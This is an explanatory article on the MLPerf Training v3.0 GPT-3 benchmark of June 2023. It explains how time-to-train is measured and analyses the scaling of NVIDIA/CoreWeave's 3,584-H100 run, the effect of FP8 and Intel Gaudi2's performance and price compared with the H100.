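# MLPerf Training v3.0 (June 2023): the GPT-3 benchmark and the first H100 large-language-model results

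## What did the GPT-3 test ask a computer to do?

MLPerf Training is a suite of benchmarks that measure how long a computer system takes to train a neural network to a fixed level of quality. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of technology companies, academics and research institutes, runs the suite and publishes results in dated rounds. It published the v3.0 round on 27 June 2023, with more than 250 results from 16 submitters. According to MLCommons' press release, *MLPerf Results Show Rapid AI Performance Gains*, the round added a redesigned recommender system test and the suite's first large language model test. The language model was a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

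The fastest entry, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, finished in 10.9 minutes. The test covered only a small fraction of a full GPT-3 training run, early in the process. The test stayed in the suite until the v5.0 round of June 2025, when MLCommons (2025) replaced it with one based on Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B.

### What the score measures

An MLPerf score is the time to train, measured in minutes from the start of the timed run until the model reaches the quality target. Throughput, the number of training examples a system processes per second, would be simpler to measure but is easy to inflate. As Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* explains, a submitter can raise throughput just by enlarging the batch, the group of examples processes before each update of the model. Bigger batches keep more chips busy, but the model may then need more examples to reach the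 same quality. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) report in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* that ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed about 64 passes through its training data with batches of about 4,000 images and more than 80 with batches of 16,000, which meant about 30% more computation. Low-precision arithmetic carries a similar risk because it speeds up every step, but the loss of accuracy may appear only late in training. Time to train reflects both the faster processing and any extra training needed to reach the target.

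Timing starts when the system first touches training or validation data and stops when the model meets the target on the validation data, which submitters may not train on. The measured time includes the periodic quality checks. The rules that Mattson and colleagues describe exclude cluster start-up, the one-time conversion of the dataset to a convenient format, and up to 20 minutes of building and compiling the model. They explain the last exclusion by saying that compilation hardly matters in an industrial training run, which lasts far longer than a benchmark. If the same allowance applied in 2023, it was nearly twice as long as the winning GPT-3 run, which took 10.9 minutes. That time measures training speed, and a customer who had just switched on the same cluster would have waited longer for a result.

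Two training runs on the same machine take different times because the order of the data and the rounding of numbers vary by chance. Submitters therefore repeat each test, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. For v3.0, Dell lists a minimum of 40 runs for medical image segmentation, 10 for the older language model BERT and only 3 for GPT-3. A published GPT-3 time is therefore the time of a single run, the median of three, and MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* also describes the scoring this way. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation at "very roughly" 5% either way for tests outside imaging, so a gap of two or three percent between GPT-3 entries means little.

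Entries fall into two divisions. In the closed division, submitters must use the same model, data preparation, optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates) and quality target as the reference implementation, MLCommons' published code. They may rewrite that code for their own chips as long as the mathematics stays equivalent. The open division accepts any model or method that reaches the target on the same data. Closed-division results are the appropriate ones for comparing chips. In that division, a program also compares how much data each entry and the reference needed, because an entry that needs much less is probably not doing the same training.

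Results are also labeled by availability. Under the 2024 version of MLCommons' submission rules, a cloud system counts as available only if it has a price, an outside customer has already rented it, there is public evidence that it is on offer, and other customers can reasonably get it by the submission date. Equipment for a customer's own premises must meet the same conditions for purchase. For the largest systems, the rules allow limited supply and a wait of a few months. Preview systems are not yet on the market. The submitter must enter a preview system again as an available system, normally in the next round, and match its earlier performance, or MLCommons marks the earlier result invalid. All other systems go into a category for research, development and internal systems. NVIDIA had entered the H100 as a preview in the previous round, and in v3.0 it made all its entries, including the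 joint ones with CoreWeave, in the available category.

Before publication, the submitters inspect one another's code and file objections. A committee of submitters and working-group chairs settles them. The rules explicitly let members vote on their own companies' entries, relying on a "balance of interests" among competitors.

### Why GPT-3 needs dozens of chips

Most networks in the suite can run on one processor, but David Kanter, the executive director of MLCommons, said GPT-3 needs at least 64 in an IEEE Spectrum article that StatNano (2023) reprinted. It needs that many because of how much memory it uses. According to Kanter's slides, which the events company Kisaco Research hosts, the parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100, the NVIDIA accelerator used in most of the GPT-3 entries, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

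Training also needs working data for every parameter. The test uses the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages per parameter, and systems that compute with 16-bit numbers usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of each parameter. These three extra numbers take four bytes each, which brings the total, including the 16-bit parameters, to about 2.45 terabytes. Storing that takes 31 H100s, not counting the intermediate results of the computation.

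Engineers have three ways of dividing such a job, and large training runs generally combine them, as Intel (2023) did in its own entry:

- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight groups would hold 12 each, and every text sequence would pass through the groups in order. The last group has nothing to do until the first work arrives, and engineers cut each batch into small pieces to shorten the wait.
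- Tensor parallelism divides the work within a layer. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's large matrices and computes part of the product, and the chips then combine their partial results. They have to do this in every layer, so the links between them must be very fast. Engineers usually keep this kind of splitting inside a single server.
- Data parallelism copies the whole model. Each copy processes different sequences, and the copies then average the corrections they have calculated, so that all of them make the same update.

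Suppose one copy of the model is split across 64 chips, eight ways by layers and eight ways within layers. A cluster of 512 chips then holds eight copies. If the global batch size (the number of sequences the whole cluster processes before each update) is 1,536, each copy processes 192 sequences and then exchanges corrections with the others. Clusters larger than this mostly add more copies. Each copy then processes fewer sequences between exchanges unless the batch also grows, and a larger batch may require more training before the model reaches the target.

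The number format also affects training speed. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses 8. Numbers with fewer bits take less memory and less time to move, and chips with the right circuits can do more operations per second on them. They are also less precise, since 8 bits can distinguish at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. FP8 therefore works only in certain layers, while other parts of the network need 16 or 32 bits. The IEEE Spectrum article, as reprinted by StatNano, describes working out which layers can use FP8 as the key to the technique. MLPerf's rules permit both formats. NVIDIA used FP8 in some layers of its GPT-3 entries, and Intel ran its Gaudi2 accelerators in BF16. Submitters can reduce precision only so far, because a run earns no score if the model fails to reach the quality target.

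### From checkpoint to target

The training text comes from C4 (Colossal Cleaned Common Crawl), a public collection of about 365 million English-language passages from the web. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, so the benchmark could not repeat the original training exactly. MLCommons also changed the model. It used a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), built with SentencePiece. It also removed a shortcut from the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. Alternate layers in OpenAI's model covered only part of the preceding text, while every layer in the MLPerf version covers all of it. The model's size and its sequence length of 2,048 tokens stayed the same.

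Every submitter starts from the same checkpoint, which MLCommons made by training a model from random parameters for 4,000 iterations at a global batch size of 1,536, or about 12.6 billion tokens. (MLCommons gives the figure as "12.6T", or trillion, which must be a mistake.) The checkpoint's training used text from the first 768 of C4's 1,024 files, and the timed part uses text from the last 256, so submitters train on text that is new to the model.

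Starting from a checkpoint keeps the test short and skips the early part of training, when Mattson and colleagues found that runs differ far more from one another than they do later. The same approach failed when MLCommons first tried it for the Llama test that succeeded GPT-3. Runs from a checkpoint trained on 32 billion tokens varied too much to make a usable benchmark, so the designers had to start from Meta's finished model. The GPT-3 checkpoint was stable enough, even though it was trained on less than half as much text as the rejected checkpoint.

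Once the clock is running, the system processes a batch, updates the parameters and repeats. After every 24,576 sequences it stops to measure the model's log perplexity on about 24,600 passages of held-out text, a twentieth of C4's validation set. Log perplexity is the average error in predicting the next token:

log perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the held-out text, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. Training starts from a checkpoint with a value of about 2.777, and timing stops at the first evaluation where the value reaches 2.69.

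The improvement is small. Raising e to the power of each figure gives the ordinary perplexity, which falls from about 16.1 to 14.7. Roughly speaking, the model starts out as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, and ends as if it were choosing among fewer than 15. These values hold only for this text and this tokenizer, because a tokenizer that splits words differently changes what the model has to predict. Comparing them with another language model's perplexity would therefore be a mistake.

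How much training does the improvement take? Itay Hubara, who took part in an MLCommons email discussion of the results, put it at about 1.2 billion tokens for batch sizes of 1,536 and 2,048. Kanter's figure in the same discussion was about 1.3 billion. With the lower number, the quantities work out as follows:

| Stage | Sequences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the checkpoint (not timed) | 6,144,000 | 12.6 billion |
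| Interval between two evaluations | 24,576 | 50.3 million |
| Timed part, 24 intervals | 589,824 | 1.2 billion |

At a batch size of 1,536, there are 16 updates between evaluations, so a timed run has fewer than 400 updates and can end only at one of about 24 evaluations. A model that narrowly misses the target at one evaluation must train on another 50 million tokens before the next, which adds about 4% to its time. Two equally fast systems can therefore differ by about 4% by chance.

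### How large a share of GPT-3's training was it?

Each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic throughout training, so the share of tokens processed is also the share of the work done. But those involved in the round described that share in three different ways.

In an email announcing the results to MLCommons members, *Congratulations to Tiny and Training on new benchmarks and results!* (2023), Kanter put the test at about 0.3% of GPT-3. When a recipient asked what that meant, Hubara said it was 1.2 billion tokens out of 400 billion. EE Times, in an article excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Chips* (2023), gave 0.4% without stating the total. The total was probably 300 billion, the number of tokens on which OpenAI trained the original model, since 1.2 billion is exactly 0.4% of that. Intel called the test a "1% representative slice", also without stating the total, and still used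 the 1% figure a year later in a statement included in AIwire's *MLPerf Training 4.0* (2024). For 1.2 billion tokens to be 1%, the full run would have to be 120 billion tokens, which matches neither of the other totals.

Of the three figures, 0.4% is the best for comparing the test with OpenAI's training of GPT-3. On that scale, the checkpoint is 4.2% of the way through GPT-3's training and the target is at about 4.6%. The choice of figure matters because people who estimate the length of a full run from an MLPerf score divide by this share. Compared with using 0.4%, using 0.3% makes the estimate a third longer, and using 1% makes it less than half as long.

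### How MLCommons built the test

Almost no one could have run the test if it had required training GPT-3 in full. IEEE Spectrum estimated that a complete run could take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and EE Times thought it might take months. The smallest system in the round, with 256 accelerators, took a little over seven hours to complete the timed part, which was 0.4% of the full training. At that rate, a complete run would take more than ten weeks, and the rules call for three runs. "We wanted to keep the runtime reasonable," Kanter told IEEE Spectrum. Even so, he described GPT-3 to VentureBeat as by far the most computationally demanding test in the suite. BERT, the suite's older language model, has 340 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

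To make a short stretch of training represent the full run, the designers then had to decide where to place the checkpoint, how far beyond it to set the target and how often to evaluate. Ritika Borkar, an NVIDIA engineer who co-chaired the working group behind the suite, told IEEE Spectrum that this took "a lot of experiments". In the email to members, Kanter wrote that the test had "required more compute than a single run of the original GPT3". Training the checkpoint once takes only about 4% of the compute of such a run. Nearly all the rest presumably went on trial runs and on the reference runs that MLCommons uses to check how quickly each entry converges.

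## How did 3,584 H100s finish in 10.9 minutes?

Five GPT-3 entries used H100s. NVIDIA submitted two from Pre-Eos, one of its own supercomputers, and three jointly with CoreWeave from a cluster in CoreWeave's cloud. The last column of the table compares each run with the smallest one.

| System | H100s | Time to train (minutes) | Accelerator-hours | Scaling efficiency from 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
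| Pre-Eos | 512 | 64.3 | 549 | 100% |
| Pre-Eos | 768 | 44.8 | 573 | 96% |
| CoreWeave | 768 | about 45.4 | about 581 | about 94% |
| CoreWeave | 1,536 | just under 24 | about 610 | about 90% |
| CoreWeave | 3,584 | 10.94 | 653 | 84% |

NVIDIA published the Pre-Eos times, and an EE Times article excerpted by Climateer Investing gives the fastest one to two decimal places. NAND Research's *NVIDIA H100 Dominates New MLPerf v3.0 Benchmark Results* puts the time for 1,536 GPUs at "nearly 24 minutes" and describes that system as half the size of the largest, though 1,536 is 43% of 3,584. For CoreWeave's run on 768 GPUs, NVIDIA says only that performance was "nearly identical" to that of Pre-Eos. The 45.4 minutes in the table is the value that fits NVIDIA's figure for scaling efficiency.

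### How well the job scaled

Scaling efficiency is the speedup from adding GPUs divided by the factor by which their number grew:

efficiency = (T₁ / T₂) ÷ (N₂ / N₁)

T₁ and N₁ are the time and number of GPUs in the smaller run, and T₂ and N₂ are those in the larger run. On Pre-Eos, going from 512 to 768 GPUs (1.5 times as many) made training 1.44 times as fast, an efficiency of 96%.

NVIDIA reports 89% scaling efficiency from 768 to 3,584 GPUs, an increase by a factor of 4.67. With Pre-Eos's 44.8 minutes as the baseline, the speedup is 4.10 and the efficiency is 88%. An efficiency of 89% requires a baseline of about 45.4 minutes, so NVIDIA probably used CoreWeave's own 768-GPU run. That is also the better baseline, because both runs then come from the same cluster.

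Efficiency was roughly 95% from 768 to 1,536 GPUs and roughly 94% from 1,536 to 3,584, a loss of about 5% per doubling in both steps. Scaling did not suddenly become worse at any size, though it can on other systems. CoreWeave's *MLPerf v6.0 Results* gives 89.6% for the doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 newer GPUs and 76.5% for the next doubling.

These percentages are approximate. Each time is the median of only three runs, and a 5% error in one time changes the efficiency by about 5%. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* describes one protection against lucky runs, which is that if an entry reaches the target with less training than the reference needed, MLCommons adjusts its time to match the expected amount of training. Even so, the difference between 88% and 89% is too small to be meaningful, and the 96% on Pre-Eos might be 92% or 100%. But chance doesn't easily explain the drop to 84% between 512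 and 3,584 GPUs.

The fastest run therefore used 19% more accelerator-hours than the smallest one and finished 5.9 times as fast. At the $2.23 an hour that NAND Research quotes for renting an H100 from CoreWeave, the extra GPU time would add about $230 to the smallest run's cost of roughly $1,200. NAND Research also gives 548 hours, "about 23 days", as the training time for a single H100. That figure is calculated by multiplying 512 GPUs by 64.3 minutes rather than measured, since a single H100 cannot hold the model.

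### FP8 and the software

Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication. The version of the H100 used here has circuits for this that peak at about 990 trillion operations a second in BF16 and about 1,980 trillion in FP8.

Eight bits can cover only a narrow range of values. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, a software library, therefore multiplies each matrix by a scaling factor that brings its largest entries into range, then corrects for the factor after the matrix multiplication. Even so, NVIDIA used FP8 only in selected layers, and Kanter (2023), in *MLPerf*, called the format "on the frontier of feasibility" for this test.

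The run also relied heavily on two other pieces of NVIDIA software. NeMo, a framework for building language models, splits the model among the GPUs and runs the training, while the cuBLAS library carries out the matrix multiplications. According to Silverton Consulting's *MLperf results show H100 v A100 and v Habana Gaudi2 GPUs*, NVIDIA seemed to use NeMo for no other test in the round.

The software still had a lot of room for improvement. By June 2024, according to NVIDIA, 512 H100s ran the same test 27% faster than a year earlier. NVIDIA attributes the gain to changes including better FP8 code, a faster implementation of attention and more overlap between calculation and communication. Another change, which added 4%, shifted electrical power within each GPU from cache memory to the arithmetic circuits.

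### The cluster and its network

The largest run used 448 servers, each with eight H100s and two Intel Xeon processors. The cluster had more GPUs, but EE Times reported that 3,584 was the most CoreWeave could make available at one time. CoreWeave had built the cluster for Inflection AI. It contains more than 40,000 cables and 500 miles of optical fiber, according to CoreWeave's *MLPerf Results*.

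Within a server, NVIDIA's NVLink gives each H100 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, or 450 in each direction. Between servers, CoreWeave used Quantum-2 InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, with adapters that carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second each way, about a ninth of NVLink's rate. InfiniBand keeps delays short by letting GPUs in different servers exchange data without passing it through the main processors.

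This is why tensor parallelism, which exchanges data in every layer, should run over NVLink. InfiniBand can handle the less frequent exchanges of pipeline and data parallelism, but updates come faster on a larger cluster.

### Why efficiency falls as GPUs are added

We can roughly estimate the size of the losses from settings in NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks*, which are for the same 175-billion-parameter model on H100s with a 2024 version of NeMo. They split each copy of the model across 32 GPUs, dividing each layer four ways and the stack of layers eight ways. The June 2023 entries may have used other settings, but the arithmetic would be similar.

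With this arrangement, 512 GPUs hold 16 copies of the model and 3,584 GPUs hold 112. If the global batch size is 1,792 sequences in both cases, each copy processes 112 sequences per update on the smaller system and 16 on the larger.

The exchange of corrections does not shrink in the same way. Each GPU holds about 5.5 billion parameters, so its corrections come to 11 gigabytes at two bytes each. The usual method of averaging makes every GPU send about twice that amount, almost regardless of how many copies of the model there are. If each GPU has its own 50-gigabyte-per-second link, this takes about 0.44 seconds. Reaching the target takes about 329 updates at this batch size, or one every 11.7 seconds on 512 GPUs and one every 2 seconds on 3,584. The exchange is therefore equivalent to 4% of the time per update on the smaller system and 22% on the larger. Most of the exchange need not delay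 training, because GPUs can send the corrections for some layers while they are still calculating others, but the larger system has much less calculation time to overlap with it.

Idle time in the pipeline grows for a related reason. NVIDIA explains that the pipeline has to empty before each update, so that every piece of a batch uses the same parameters. The first groups of layers therefore wait at the end of a batch, just as the last groups wait at the start. Compared with the time spent working, the idle time is:

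idle time / working time = (p − 1) / (v × m)

Here p is the number of groups of GPUs, m is the number of pieces each copy splits its share of the batch into, and v is the number of separate blocks of layers each group holds. With eight groups, one block each and one sequence per piece, the ratio is 7/112, or 6%, on 512 GPUs and 7/16, or 44%, on 3,584 GPUs. NVIDIA's later settings give each group six blocks of two layers instead of one block of twelve, so work reaches the last group sooner. This cuts the idle time to about 1% on 512 GPUs and 7% on 3,584, but increases traffic between groups.

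Two results in the same list of benchmarks separate the effect of the number of GPUs from the effect of how much work each one has. With 512 GPUs and a batch of 2,048 sequences, each GPU processed 825 tokens a second. With 128 GPUs and a batch of 256, each processed 716, or 13% fewer, even though the cluster was a quarter of the size. Each copy split its share of the batch into 64 pieces in both cases, so the pipeline was idle for about the same fraction of the time. But each piece held only one sequence on the smaller cluster, instead of two. GPUs are less efficient on small pieces, and each copy also had half as much to calculate between exchanges.

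The CPUs can also become a bottleneck. They issue operations to the GPUs, and when every operation is short, the time spent issuing them starts to matter. NVIDIA wrote in 2024 that this overhead becomes more noticeable at several thousand GPUs. It had just begun using CUDA Graphs, which start many GPU operations with one instruction, in its language model entries, so the 2023 runs did not use them.

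A larger batch would ease all of these problems. Hubara's estimate of the tokens needed was the same for batch sizes of 1,536 and 2,048, so within that narrow range a larger batch doesn't seem to require more text. But to give each of the 112 copies as many sequences per update as each of the 16 copies had on 512 GPUs, the batch would have to grow to 12,544 sequences. The model would then get only about 47 updates from the same amount of text, and it would very probably need much more text to reach the target.

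### How much of the hardware's speed did the run use?

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections. For 175 billion parameters and 1.2 billion tokens, this comes to:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁹) = 1.26 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing the total number of operations by 3,584 GPUs and 656 seconds gives about 540 trillion operations a second for each GPU. This is 54% of the H100's peak in BF16 and 27% of its peak in FP8. The same calculation for the 512-GPU run gives about 640 trillion operations a second for each GPU.

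The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. If the run needed Kanter's figure of 1.3 billion tokens, the result for 3,584 GPUs rises to 580 trillion. The formula also leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which adds about 3% for a model of this shape, and the timed evaluations. Each evaluation covers 11.5 million tokens, according to Kanter's slides, and needs only the two operations per parameter for prediction, but 24 of them still add nearly 8% to the arithmetic.

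NVIDIA's figures for later rounds provide a check on the simple estimate. In November 2023, NVIDIA reported 797 trillion operations a second per H100 after making its 512- and 768-GPU runs about 10% faster. In June 2024, it reported 904 trillion on 512 GPUs, after the 27% improvement. Removing either speedup gives 710 to 730 trillion for the v3.0 run on 512 GPUs, about 12% above the simple estimate. Either the evaluations and the missing part of attention together, or a slightly higher token count, would account for almost all of that gap. If the same correction applies to the largest run, its GPUs each sustained about 600 trillion operations a second, or 30% of the FP8 peak.

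No run could have come close to 100%. Some layers used slower 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, and steps such as updating the parameters depend more on memory speed than on calculation speed. The GPUs also spent part of each update waiting for data or for one another.

Nobody entered the same H100s running in BF16 alone, but the figures give indirect evidence that FP8 made a real difference. The 512-GPU run reached 710 trillion operations a second per GPU, which is 72% of the BF16 peak. In earlier work with 3,072 A100s, the H100's predecessor, NVIDIA achieved 502 quadrillion operations a second. That is 163 trillion per GPU, or about half of the A100's 16-bit peak. Reaching 72% with 16-bit arithmetic would have required exceptionally efficient software, so FP8 probably supplied a good part of the speed. The comparison doesn't show how much, because the model and the software were different too.

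### Cloud and on-premises machines

If CoreWeave's cluster took 45.4 minutes with 768 GPUs, it was about 1% slower than Pre-Eos with the same number. Allowing for rounding in NVIDIA's efficiency figure, the gap was at most about 2%. That is well within the variation between runs, so renting the GPUs did not measurably slow training.

NVIDIA credits this to the low latency of CoreWeave's InfiniBand network. That is plausible, given how often the GPUs have to exchange data, but neither company entered the same job on a slower network, so the round did not test it. The two systems were also very similar in other respects, since both had H100s and one CPU for every four GPUs, and NVIDIA took part in both submissions. CoreWeave's "bare-metal" servers run a customer's programs directly on the hardware, without the software layer that many clouds use to share one machine among several customers.

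The result therefore applies to a cloud built much like a supercomputer, and a customer who rents virtual machines on a slower, shared network could train much more slowly. But the result was not unique to CoreWeave. In the next round, NVIDIA and Microsoft's Azure cloud each ran the test on 10,752 H100s, and their times were within about 2% of each other.

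## How did Intel's Gaudi2 compare?

Intel's Gaudi2 was the only chip other than the H100 in the GPT-3 test. Habana Labs, the part of Intel that designs chips for neural networks, launched it in May 2022. In June 2023 an H100 trained the model about 3.6 times as fast as a Gaudi2. By November, Intel had cut the factor to about 2 by improving its software. Intel argued that Gaudi2 was still the better value, but that depends on prices, which MLPerf does not record.

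According to StatNano's reprint of IEEE Spectrum, Gaudi2 uses the same 7-nanometer manufacturing process as NVIDIA's older A100, while the H100 uses a newer 5-nanometer process, which fits more circuits into the same area. Gaudi2 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so the 2.45 terabytes of parameters and optimizer data for GPT-3 would fit on 26 chips instead of 31. Intel (2024) explains in a white paper on Gaudi2's successor that extra memory allows larger batches and can avoid recomputing some intermediate results. Gaudi2 also has 24 built-in Ethernet ports, each carrying 100 gigabits per second, that connect chips within a server and between servers. H100 systems use NVLink within a server and separate InfiniBand adapters between servers.

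### Two entries and a scaling figure

Intel entered a system of 256 Gaudi2s, which took 442.6 minutes, and one of 384, which took 311.9. Both ran in BF16 on PyTorch, a widely used framework, with DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that splits large models among chips. Intel reported "near-linear 95% scaling" between the two, and the times bear this out:

(442.6 / 311.9) ÷ (384 / 256) = 1.419 ÷ 1.5 = 94.6%

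Gaudi2's 95% scaling efficiency is comparable to the 96% NVIDIA achieved on Pre-Eos when going from 512 to 768 GPUs, and the difference is within the variation between runs. NVIDIA's 89% figure is not a like-for-like comparison because it covers a 4.67-fold increase in GPUs.

Losses also compound, so if Gaudi2 lost another 5.4% of its efficiency each time the cluster grew by half, its efficiency would be about 81% on a cluster 4.67 times as large. But a 5% error in one of Intel's two times would move that projection to 67% or 97%, so the two entries are almost no help in predicting how thousands of Gaudi2s would perform. Byrne wrote in *MLPerf Benchmarks GPT Training Times* that both companies' chips showed good scaling, but Intel showed this only for a small increase in size between two small clusters.

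Intel's clusters also had an easier job because they updated the model less often. The instructions Intel-HabanaLabs published for a 2024 entry split each copy of the model across 64 chips. If the 2023 entries did the same, 384 chips held six copies, and at a batch size of 1,536 each copy processed 256 sequences per update. An update took about 49 seconds, compared with roughly 2 seconds on the 3,584 H100s. With that much calculation between exchanges of data, even a slow network would delay training only slightly.

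A better test of scaling came a year later, when Intel ran the benchmark on 1,024 Gaudi2s in 66.9 minutes (TechPowerUp, 2024). Scaling efficiency was 86% relative to Intel's best 384-chip time, from November 2023. The 1,024-chip run used software with seven more months of development, so efficiency with unchanged software was probably lower.

### How much faster was an H100?

Multiplying chips by hours allows a comparison between clusters of different sizes. The 384 Gaudi2s used 1,996 accelerator-hours and the 512 H100s used 549, a ratio of 3.6. This matches the per-chip figure in the IEEE Spectrum article. If both times were off by 5% in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 3.3 or as high as 4.0. The ratio falls to 3.1 against the 3,584-GPU H100 run, which scaled less efficiently.

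The ratio also depends on software, not only on the chips. Silverton Consulting doubted whether anyone should compare GPU speeds on this test, partly because the two companies' software frameworks were so different.

Based on the number of operations in the test and Intel's time, each Gaudi2 performed about 175 trillion operations a second, close to the 163 trillion per A100 in NVIDIA's earlier work. The models and software differed, but in BF16 Gaudi2 seems to have roughly matched the A100, which was made on the same process. Intel had already reported in 2022 that Gaudi2 beat the A100 on ResNet-50 and BERT.

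CoreWeave made the gap look much wider by saying that its result was "more than 29x faster than the next best competitor" and that its system was "4x larger". Intel's time of 311.9 minutes was 28.5 times CoreWeave's 10.94, which rounds to 29 but does not exceed it. CoreWeave's system had 3,584 chips and Intel's had 384, so a factor of 9.3 came from having more chips and the remaining factor of 3.1 from having faster ones. The "4x larger" figure therefore does not describe Intel's system. It comes closer to NVIDIA's own 768-GPU entries, which the CoreWeave run beat by a factor of only about 4. CoreWeave repeated both numbers in 2025.

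On smaller tests the chips were much closer. Silverton Consulting compared Dell servers containing eight H100s with Intel servers containing eight Gaudi2s:

| Test | 8 H100s (minutes) | 8 Gaudi2s (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 13.5 | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| 3D U-Net (medical image segmentation) | 12.2 | 20.5 | 1.7 |

Number formats probably explain part of the difference between these ratios and 3.6. In the previous round, according to Habana Labs, the H100 was 11% faster than Gaudi2 on ResNet-50 but 59% faster on BERT, where NVIDIA used FP8 and Intel used BF16. NVIDIA also used FP8 for GPT-3, which consists mostly of the same kind of layers as BERT. The other obvious difference is that GPT-3 has to run across many servers, while these tests ran inside one.

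### Intel's case and the next round

Intel's Gaudi2 systems trained GPT-3 without FP8 in the June 2023 results. The chip had circuits for FP8, but the software did not yet support it for GPT-3 training. Jordan Plawner, Intel's senior director of AI products, told IEEE Spectrum that the systems were running "with one hand tied behind their back". He expected FP8 support in September, and said that Gaudi2 would then be "competitive" with the H100 and would beat it on combined price and performance.

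The second argument was cost, both of servers and of whole systems. The third was that Intel's entry used standard software "out of the box", so customers could expect similar results without special tuning. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because NVIDIA had published all the software behind its own entries and H100 customers could run it.

Results from the v3.1 round of November 2023 supported the FP8 argument. The same number of Gaudi2s finished in 153.58 minutes, 2.03 times as fast as in June, and Intel credited FP8 for the speedup. Other software improvements probably helped, because halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed of matrix multiplication at best, and training also involves other work.

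NVIDIA's software was improving over the same period. The table compares Intel's largest entry in each round with 512 H100s. The H100 figures for the two later rounds come from NVIDIA's reported speedups of about 10% and 27%.

| Round | Gaudi2s | Time (minutes) | Gaudi2 accelerator-hours | H100 accelerator-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3.0, June 2023 | 384 | 311.9 | 1,996 | 549 | 3.6 |
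| v3.1, November 2023 | 384 | 153.58 | 983 | about 500 | 2.0 |
| v4.0, June 2024 | 1,024 | 66.9 | 1,142 | about 430 | 2.6 |

Some of the speedup in 2024 came from Intel's larger cluster, but its 1,024 Gaudi2s were still slightly slower than 512 H100s had been a year earlier.

Gaudi2 was still only half as fast as the H100 once both chips used FP8. Slow links inside Intel's servers may be part of the reason. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Shows Intel Gaudi2 is 4x Better Performance Per Dollar* suspected that Gaudi2's direct Ethernet links were too slow for splitting GPT-3 among chips. But Gaudi2 was also about half as fast on Stable Diffusion, an image generator small enough to fit on one chip. In the same round, 64 Gaudi2s took 20.2 minutes on it and 64 H100s took about 10. Since that model does not need splitting, the links are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

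### Did Gaudi2 beat the H100 on price?

For a given job, the cheaper chip is the one with the lower product of accelerator-hours and price per hour. Gaudi2 therefore wins if:

price of a Gaudi2 hour / price of an H100 hour < H100 accelerator-hours / Gaudi2 accelerator-hours

To train the model for less money than an H100, a Gaudi2 had to cost less than 0.27 times as much per hour in June 2023, and less than about 0.5 times as much in November. At the $2.23 an hour that NAND Research quoted for an H100 at CoreWeave, that meant less than about $0.61 an hour in June, or about $1.13 in November.

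ServeTheHome understood that a Gaudi2 cost less than half as much as an H100, with possibly larger savings on the rest of the system. If so, Gaudi2 at least matched the H100 on performance per dollar in November, and Plawner's forecast may have come true. To match it in June, a Gaudi2 would have had to cost closer to a quarter as much as an H100.

ServeTheHome's headline claim of a fourfold advantage came from an NVIDIA chart that showed 1,024 H100s training Stable Diffusion about 8 times as fast as 64 Gaudi2s. The H100 system had 16 times as many chips at more than twice the price each, so it would cost over 32 times as much, or about 4 times as much per unit of speed. Another reader pointed out that going from 64 to 1,024 H100s had made training only 4 times as fast, so the comparison set an inefficiently large H100 system against a small Gaudi2 one. With 64 chips on each side, the H100s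 were twice as fast for about twice the price.

None of this can be checked against MLPerf, because its published results list the hardware, software and time but no price. A buyer would also have to count the cost of servers, networking, electricity and the engineers' time needed to move existing code to a new chip, as well as any discounts. Pirzada argued in *Intel’s Gaudi2 Chip Is The Only Alternative To NVIDIA GPUs* that only the total cost of ownership allows a proper comparison, but added that the comparison might not matter because demand for H100s far exceeded supply. ServeTheHome reported that Gaudi2 was also in short supply, though less so.

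Intel's later evidence on cost was also weak. In 2024 Intel cited a customer, Seekr, which reported savings of "40% up to 400%" on selected AI workloads in Intel's cloud. Savings can't exceed 100% of the original cost, so the 400% figure must measure something else.

### The companies that did not enter

EE Times, in an article excerpted by Climateer Investing, found it surprising that Google, Graphcore and AMD were missing from the GPT-3 test. Google and Graphcore had entered earlier rounds, but none of the three is on MLCommons' list of v3.0 submitters, so they skipped the whole round.

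Their absence left buyers with no audited way to compare those companies' chips with the H100 on a large language model, but it is weak evidence about the chips themselves. Google is the clearest case, because its chips very probably trained the checkpoint that every submitter started from. The checkpoint's folder name in Intel-HabanaLabs' instructions contains "tpuv4", the name of a Google accelerator. SemiAnalysis' *GPT Model Training Competition Heats Up* reported that Cohere was also building language models on Google's chips. ServeTheHome reported that Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, sold more than $1 billion of equipment without entering MLPerf.

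The suspicion is more reasonable for AMD and Graphcore. SemiAnalysis called it "very telling" that they, like Intel, had not shown their hardware training massive models in large clusters. Intel's two entries partly answered that criticism, but AMD and Graphcore left it unanswered. A company may also stay out of a round because benchmarking takes engineers and hardware that it would rather use for customers. XPU.pub's *Nvidia and Google Train to Win* (2024) gave that explanation when Intel skipped the v4.1 round of November 2024, noting that few customers bought Gaudi for training. It also said AMD's customers mostly wanted chips for running finished models.

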